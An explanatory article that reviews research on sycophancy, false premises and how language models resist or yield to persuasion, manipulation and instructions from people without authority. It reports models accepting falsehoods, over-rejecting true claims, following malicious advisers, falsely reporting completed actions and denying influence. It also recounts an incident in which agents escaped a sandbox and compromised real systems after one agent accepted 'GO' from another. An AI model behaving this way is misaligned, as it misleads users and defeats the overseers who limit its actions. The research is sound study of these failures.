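*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on self-contradictory mathematics problems, where the right response is to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2 accepted 36% of them, even at a high reasoning setting. The figure rose to 70% when the researchers excluded problems that were too hard for the model. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the 70%, but the model may have failed to check the problems, or noticed the contradictions and carried on. RLHF amplified the tendency, and a further round of preference training increased it again.

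Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim into five requests, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for it. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Because they included true claims as well as false ones, their results can show whether reasoning made models more discerning or only more inclined to object:

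| Model | Agreed with true claims, without → with reasoning | Disagreed with false claims, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% → 75.1% | 45.1% → 58.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 76.8% → 69.8% | 54.7% → 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.0% → 77.3% | 59.7% → 66.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3% → 74.1% | 63.3% → 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4% → 82.8% | 71.6% → 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% → 86.2% | 68.6% → 73.7% |

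Much of Qwen 3 8B's gain on false claims seems to come from disagreeing more often in general, since it also agreed with fewer true claims. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged about 5 percentage points more of the false claims and lost at most one point on the true ones, which suggests they became slightly better at telling the two apart. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, but partly because they gave fewer neutral answers. They also became worse at recognising claims that were partly true.

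Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% of those in the most insistent requests. But some of those requests were explicitly for an article supporting the claim, and a model that writes one may be following instructions rather than hiding its opinion.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported false claims. The model expressed uncertainty while reasoning in 57% of cases, and in 43% it selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Some errors therefore seem to have come from the model going along with claims it doubted, but many others apparently began with a small factual mistake that it then built on.

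Reasoning can also make agreement harder to recognise. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six older models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen-2.5-7B followed a user's hint on 38% of the questions it had answered correctly without one when it answered immediately, and on 8% when it reasoned first. Most of the other models also improved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 8% to 17%. On factual questions, reasoning that led a model towards the suggested answer often contained contradictions, miscalculations or invented facts. A user might find such an answer more convincing than simple agreement.

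Newer models may do better, but the published figures don't suggest the problem is solved. In Anthropic's April 2026 results, summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on a false-premise test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 95.4% on the MASK benchmark, which measures honesty under pressure. The two tests use different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they show a model that rarely lies under pressure can still do noticeably worse with false premises.

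### Does the model still hold the right answer?

A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer might still have produced the right one internally. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for evidence of this in seven small models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions and added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often they switched away from a right answer.

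A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would favor if it stopped at each one. When the prompt didn't include the user's mistaken opinion, Llama 3.1 8B developed a preference for the right answer in its later layers. When the prompt did include it, the model began to favor the wrong answer at about layer 19. It never formed a strong preference for the right answer, so it doesn't seem to have settled on the truth and then suppressed it.

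Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models and reached a different conclusion. A small set of attention heads, components that pass information between words, carried a signal that a statement was false, both when the model judged the statement alone and when a user pressed it to agree. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (from 69% to 70%).

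This is good evidence that the heads help the model resist a mistaken user. It is weaker evidence that the model knows the user is wrong, because the model can judge statements without the heads' signal, so that signal can't be its only information about whether they are true. In another model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% both before and after the heads were silenced. If half of the statements were false, guessing would also score 50%, so this result can't show that any knowledge survived.

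Both studies could still be right. Someone can sense that Einstein didn't win the Nobel Prize for relativity without recalling that he won it for the photoelectric effect. A model might likewise detect that something is wrong without identifying an alternative.

Another possibility is that the user's claim changes what the model believes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. If the models were agreeing to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer. But the user's false belief influenced them by a similar amount in both conditions.

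The experiment doesn't completely rule out a desire to please. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would count towards their score, which may have weakened that desire. A model that had learned to agree out of habit might also do so regardless of who was watching. Still, the result suggests that some of what looks like flattery is credulity. A model isn't being dishonest when it repeats an unsupported claim that it believes, so training it to say what it believes wouldn't solve the problem.

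### Better judgment or more disagreement

Pandey trained two small models to agree with mistaken users less often, which reduced sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other. The models' internal signal that a statement was false stayed about as easy to detect. The training seems to have changed how the models acted on that signal more than their ability to recognise errors.

To learn whether such changes improve a model's judgment, researchers also need to test it with users who are right. *Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between a principled reply and a sycophantic one in 420 cases. A model that always chose the less agreeable reply could do well on this test without understanding the question.

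In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared several ways of getting models to challenge false premises, including special prompts, fact-checking and fine-tuning. They also included questions with true premises. In almost all settings, methods that caught more false premises did worse on the true-premise questions.

Fact-checking was the main weakness. The researchers gave models individual premises and asked whether each was true. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash without outside sources, with sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from them. A negative c means that the model leaned towards rejecting premises:

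| Premises | Reasoning | False ones rejected | True ones rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About cancer | off | 93% | 67% | 1.03 | −0.96 |
| About cancer | on | 98% | 78% | 1.27 | −1.42 |
| General facts | off | 92% | 26% | 2.07 | −0.39 |
| General facts | on | 92% | 28% | 2.00 | −0.43 |

On the cancer questions, reasoning made the model even more inclined to reject premises. Its d′ also rose, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that models tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify.

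This is harmful because most questions have true premises. When the researchers checked 100 real questions to chatbots, about 13 contained a false premise. If a checker with the error rates in the table's top row examined one premise in each of 1,000 such questions, it would catch about 121 of the 130 false premises but also reject about 585 of the 870 true ones. Only 17% of its objections would be right.

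At the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored best overall. That score weights a needless correction and a missed false premise equally, which may not be reasonable for questions about cancer treatment. People without medical training may also make false assumptions about cancer more often than chatbot users do in general.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar trade-off in how models respond to suggestions. Half of their questions were ones the model had answered correctly, paired with a wrong suggestion, and half were ones it had got wrong, paired with the right answer. These are the shares of suggestions that two of the models adopted:

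| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most suggestions from experts, textbooks and similar sources. The formula for d′ can measure how well each model distinguished these suggestions from users' suggestions, using the adoption rate for trustworthy sources as H and the rate for users as F. The result is about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 0.2 for Opus 5, so Opus 5 was much worse at telling them apart. One possible reason is that it was more confident in its original answers and so was less likely to change them, whoever made the suggestion.

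When researchers told a given model not to be sycophantic, it also became less willing to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Differences in confidence between models can't explain this change within a single model. Across the frontier models, the reductions in sycophancy and in acceptance of trustworthy suggestions had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Both results suggest that agreeing with users and learning from good sources partly depend on the same process.

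In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more of a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that in about 4,100 simulated investigations, the model was less sycophantic than earlier ones but more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5. These results are at most a hint of overcorrection, because a discouraging tone isn't the same as rejecting true claims.

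The same model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged them fairly harmless. Reducing sycophancy therefore doesn't guarantee greater honesty in other situations.

The evidence that training and prompts can make models disagree more often is stronger than the evidence that they help models judge which claims to reject. Reasoning sometimes seems to improve that judgment a little. None of these studies isolated the effect of honesty training.

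Whether a model agrees with mistaken users probably depends a great deal on its training examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Although every confirmation was true, the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Training only on mistaken users could teach a model to disagree even with users who are right, so developers who want a model to check premises should probably include both correct and mistaken users.

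## How models hold up against persuasion and manipulation

Most of the users in the previous section were simply mistaken, but salesmen, fraudsters and other AI systems may deliberately try to change what a model believes or does.

Suppose an AI agent is buying a second-hand phone for its owner. It knows the phone came out four years ago, but it gives up this correct belief when the seller keeps insisting it was two. It also believes his claim that the battery is nearly new, although he has a motive to mislead it. It then pays in full before anyone has seen the phone because he tells it to, although he has no authority over it. The agent could make this last mistake without believing anything false.

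It can be right to change one's mind. If the seller produced a dated receipt for a new battery, an agent that still refused to believe him would be stubborn rather than vigilant. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, in which a speaker openly appeals to evidence and argument, from manipulation, in which the speaker covertly exploits weaknesses in how the listener makes decisions. They add that there may be no clear line between the two, since a speaker can select only the facts that help their case.

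### Talking models out of correct answers

In 2023, Rongwu Xu and colleagues showed that persuasive conversation could lead models to accept misinformation, such as that the Earth is flat. Later models were still vulnerable. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Tan, Chin and colleagues tested nine models over three rounds of persuasion. After sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27.3% of knowledge questions correctly.

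In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade each other. One model made up to four arguments for a claim, while the other rated its agreement from 1 ("completely oppose") to 5 ("completely support"). In the misinformation test, the persuader argued for a wrong answer to each of 817 factual questions. GPT-4o resisted these falsehoods over 50% better than Llama 3.3 70B. For most persuaders, the first two arguments had the most influence.

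The researchers scored each change of opinion as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A model that goes from "completely oppose" to "neutral" scores 0.5, and so does one that goes from "neutral" to "support". The average score therefore doesn't show how often models ended up supporting a falsehood.

Some of the agreement was also superficial. Agreement fell when the researchers restated the false claim and asked for a final decision. In some conversations, the persuader had drifted towards the truth, and the other model was agreeing with the persuader's new position. But much of the persuasion went beyond politeness. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the persuaded model both stated support for the falsehood and chose it in a multiple-choice question.

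*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) used another check on GPT-4o-mini, asking the original question again without the persuasive context. It describes some conversations after which the model's answer had still changed. But a conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, so if the check removed every earlier message, a changed answer would show only that the model had been unsure to begin with.

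*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that a more recent model, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2, at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat but accepted it once the user presented the disagreement as a matter of personal trust. The model may have come to believe the claim, or it may have been playing along with the emotional appeal. The paper defines a core belief as one on which many other beliefs depend, which suggests a way to find out. Navigation, time zones and astronomy all presuppose a round Earth, so if the model still explained time zones in the usual way after accepting the claim, its beliefs probably hadn't changed much.

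### Telling correction from manipulation

A model that always gives way to users will accept falsehoods as well as valid corrections. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven models with simulated users who were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They chose questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. The user then pushed for a different answer by flatly disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating that answer or citing a textbook. The wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong.

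They used the formulas from the first section. Here H is the share of wrong answers that a model corrected, F is the share of right answers that it abandoned, and a negative c means that the model gives way readily. The ranges below cover the different kinds of pressure:

| Model | Right answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | 25% at most | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53–81% | below 0.9 |
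| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55–97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

The GPT-6 models were clearly better than the rest at giving way to the right users, but their scores may overstate how well they judged the users. A model is probably less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, even if it gives both consistently, so it could do fairly well by giving way whenever its confidence was low.

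Size didn't guarantee resistance, since Llama gave in more often than the smallest Ministral model, which has less than a twentieth as many weights. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. That may be true on average, but it doesn't reliably predict how easily a particular model can be persuaded.

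More forceful wording had little additional effect, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Models were most likely to give way at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and set of questions. Citing a textbook had a larger effect, making five of the seven models more likely to give way than plain disagreement did, and four of them worse at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong.

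That last result is surprising because the cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that could recognise the invented ones should have become better at judging users, not worse. These four models apparently treated any reference as evidence.

### Training models to resist without becoming stubborn

Rewarding models for holding firm when someone argues for a falsehood can make them stubborn without making them any better at judging arguments. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on such training examples.

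Persuasion-balanced training, a method from 2024, tries to avoid this by including good persuasion as well as bad. Two models discuss a question with a known answer. The model being trained is rewarded for keeping a right answer when its partner argues for a wrong one, and for switching from a wrong answer when its partner has the right one, so it can't earn both rewards by always resisting or always agreeing.

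Tan and colleagues tested a similar approach, training Llama 3.1 8B on both misleading and corrective persuasion. Its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. They report that the model also became more receptive to corrections, which did not happen with prompting or training only to resist. The accuracy gain alone couldn't have shown this, because a model that resisted all persuasion would also have improved. Basta and colleagues criticise earlier work on balanced training for reporting resistance and acceptance separately instead of combining them into one measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of persuasion apart.

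Balanced training could also teach a model to rely on its own confidence instead of the quality of the argument. Such a model would do well on quiz questions, where its confidence is a reasonable guide. It would be less prepared to judge a stranger's account of his own life, because it would have no answer of its own to be confident in.

Instructions seem to be a weaker remedy. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if the change held up when they reconsidered the question or had checkable support. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut the share of right answers that Llama abandoned from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that Llama corrected from 99% to 38%. With the instruction, Llama's d′ was about 0.9 and its c about +0.8, so it went from agreeing with nearly all users to disagreeing with most of them, including most of those who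 were right. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answers less often, but it did not get better at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong.

### Advice from people who stand to gain

When a model can't check a claim itself, it has to weigh the claim by its source's knowledge, motives and record, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take motives into account.

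The first experiment used a game in which two players estimate how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contains. One player sees clearer images with the same answers, and the other sees either the first player's deliberate advice or the first player's actual answer. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less in response to deliberate advice than to actual answers. They also discounted the other player's number more when competing than when cooperating.

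In the second experiment, someone recommended a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. The researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from the recommendation. They compared the models' reactions with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would reason. It assumes that a speaker considers

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

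where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. A friend who earns nothing from recommending a flat probably thinks it's a good flat. A stranger who earns $1,000 from it might recommend it whatever it's like, so his recommendation says little about its quality.

The researchers asked each model how trustworthy each speaker was, how attractive each payment was, and how good the recommended option seemed. They then calculated how a rational listener with the same views on trust and payment would rate the option. For GPT-4o and the three other large models without reasoning training, the correlations between the models' ratings and these predictions ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. The reasoning models did worse, with 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

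These correlations show that the models adjusted their trust in roughly the right pattern, but not that they adjusted it enough. A model that trusted every speaker far too much could still score 0.9 if it trusted the paid stranger a little less than the unpaid friend.

The pattern largely disappeared in realistic text. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 the transcripts of 300 paid promotions from YouTube videos, with product names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but the highest was only 0.31. The models did better with shorter transcripts, which suggests that the extra material in longer ones distracted them from the speaker's motives.

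Part of the fall may be due to a narrower range of motives. The speakers in the second experiment ranged from unpaid friends to well-paid strangers, but every YouTube channel had a sponsor. When motives vary less, they explain less of the variation in a model's judgments, even if the model is just as vigilant. The transcripts also contain information about the product, which a sensible listener would use but the mathematical account ignores.

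### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use advice when a mistake would be harmful. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, acted as agents in three kinds of task. In the first, they had to pick the best of four online listings and avoid a real scam that the marketplace had later removed. In the second, they had to find a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses. In the third, they had to choose which of four changes would repair a security flaw in a program. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

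Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. In the shopping task, malicious advice lowered their success rate by 46 percentage points on average.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal) before taking it. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents could evaluate the advice but didn't do so unprompted because they naively trusted the adviser. They suggest that training on human ratings may have caused this trust, though they didn't test this.

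This resembles truth-default theory, which holds that people seldom consider that they might be hearing a lie until something prompts them to. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) reports a related gap in ordinary conversation, where models represent what a sender is trying to do more reliably than they act on it.

But the average ratings don't prove that the agents recognised the bad advice they followed. An agent might have rated most malicious advice correctly and been misled mainly by the advice it rated too highly. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare ratings and choices case by case. The ratings also measured whether an action would serve the task, not whether the adviser was lying.

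Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program that asks the model in separate conversations what the adviser recommends, how good that action would be, and what the model would do without advice. It then updates its trust in the adviser, on a scale from 0 to 1:

new trust = old trust + ½|v| × (p − old trust)

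Here v is the model's rating of the advised action and p is the chance that the adviser is helpful, given that rating. If the model and the adviser disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser exceeds the model's estimated success rate.

These are approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes that the researchers report:

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
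|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness removed 17 of the 20 percentage points that good advice had added, although Robinson and colleagues describe it as largely keeping those benefits. If half of all advisers were malicious, agents with the harness would succeed about 70% of the time, slightly less than if they ignored all advice.

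The harness protects agents mainly by making them ignore advice, which is reasonable if they are good at the task and bad advisers are common. If trust starts at 0.5, one piece of good advice raises it to 0.5 + v²/4, where v is the rating. For a model that expects to succeed 70% of the time, the rating would have to be above 0.89 before the harness followed advice that the model disagreed with. In the shopping and coding tasks, the agent makes only one choice, so the adviser cannot build a record.

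### Obeying someone without authority

An agent can also act on an instruction without being persuaded of anything. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, which company policy allowed only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users whose identity had not been confirmed then claimed authority, cited a source, repeated the request or said that others agreed with them.

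Five models never made the change without confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and made it for at least 98% of confirmed users. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers in the first experiment, so giving way in an argument didn't predict breaking the rules.

The likely reason is that the rule gave the models something definite to check. A model that isn't sure about a physics question has no independent way to tell whether the user is right, but it can easily check whether a system message contains the word "verified". The researchers also kept only scenarios that a model handled correctly without pressure. They made an exception for Ministral 8B, which failed this check every time.

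The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations. The user had claimed authority in 45 of these. The experiment can't show whether the model believed these claims or did as it was told, because nobody asked it who the user was.

Robinson and colleagues describe a far more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was not meant to have internet access, and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran unauthorized code. It knew that it needed permission, but accepted it from another agent that had no authority to give it.

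### Losses in a real shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into giving out discount codes and, according to Anthropic, into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Poor lie detection doesn't explain most of this. A customer who asks for a discount isn't lying, and a shopkeeper can refuse without judging the customer's honesty. Claudius also recognised the problem when an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its staff discount. It announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

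Poor detection and misplaced trust mattered more when the Wall Street Journal tested a version of the shop in its newsroom. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, reporters used forged documents, including fake board minutes, to convince the system to stop trying to make a profit. It gave away stock and approved purchases such as a PlayStation 5. A more suspicious agent might have asked someone at the company whether the board had met.

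The office shop later became profitable after Anthropic upgraded the model and gave it better software and stricter procedures, although The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate it. We can't tell from the profits how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the procedures. For example, a rule that every discount needs approval would protect the agent even if it were no better at judging customers.

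### Does a model's own honesty help it resist?

As with mistaken users, honesty training would probably help most when a model gives in without changing its beliefs. It might not affect the shopkeeper, since giving a customer a discount isn't a statement of belief.

No published study seems to have trained a model to be honest and then measured its resistance to persuasion. Bozdag and colleagues argue that susceptibility to persuasion is a separate property that existing safety tests don't measure. If they are right, a good score on an honesty benchmark is weak evidence that a model can resist a fraudster's persuasion.

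Basta and colleagues come closest to measuring both. When a model had given way, they asked it whether the user's message had changed its answer. The models changed their answers only after that message, so a model that denied its influence left out what had prompted the change. In cases where a model had abandoned a right answer after an appeal to the user's word, DeepSeek denied the user's influence least often, about 1% of the time, although it gave way to wrong users far more than the GPT-6 models did. Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of these cases and Ministral 14B in 16.4%. The smallest Ministral model gave way about as readily as these two but denied the influence in at most 9% of cases.

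These results show no clear link between honesty and resistance, but the evidence is weak. The sample of seven models is too small, human coders often disagreed about which replies were denials, and some models misunderstood the question. A model may also be unable to identify what changed its answer, as in the earlier experiment with starred answers. Ministral 8B told 20% of confirmed users that it had changed their email address when it hadn't, so it may simply be bad at reporting what it has done.

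Bozdag and colleagues found that most models were more persuasive when they agreed with the claim they were defending, including when it was false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the same for debates on subjective questions. A model that believes a falsehood may therefore mislead other models more effectively than one that is lying, and a listener looking only for signs of dishonesty would find none.
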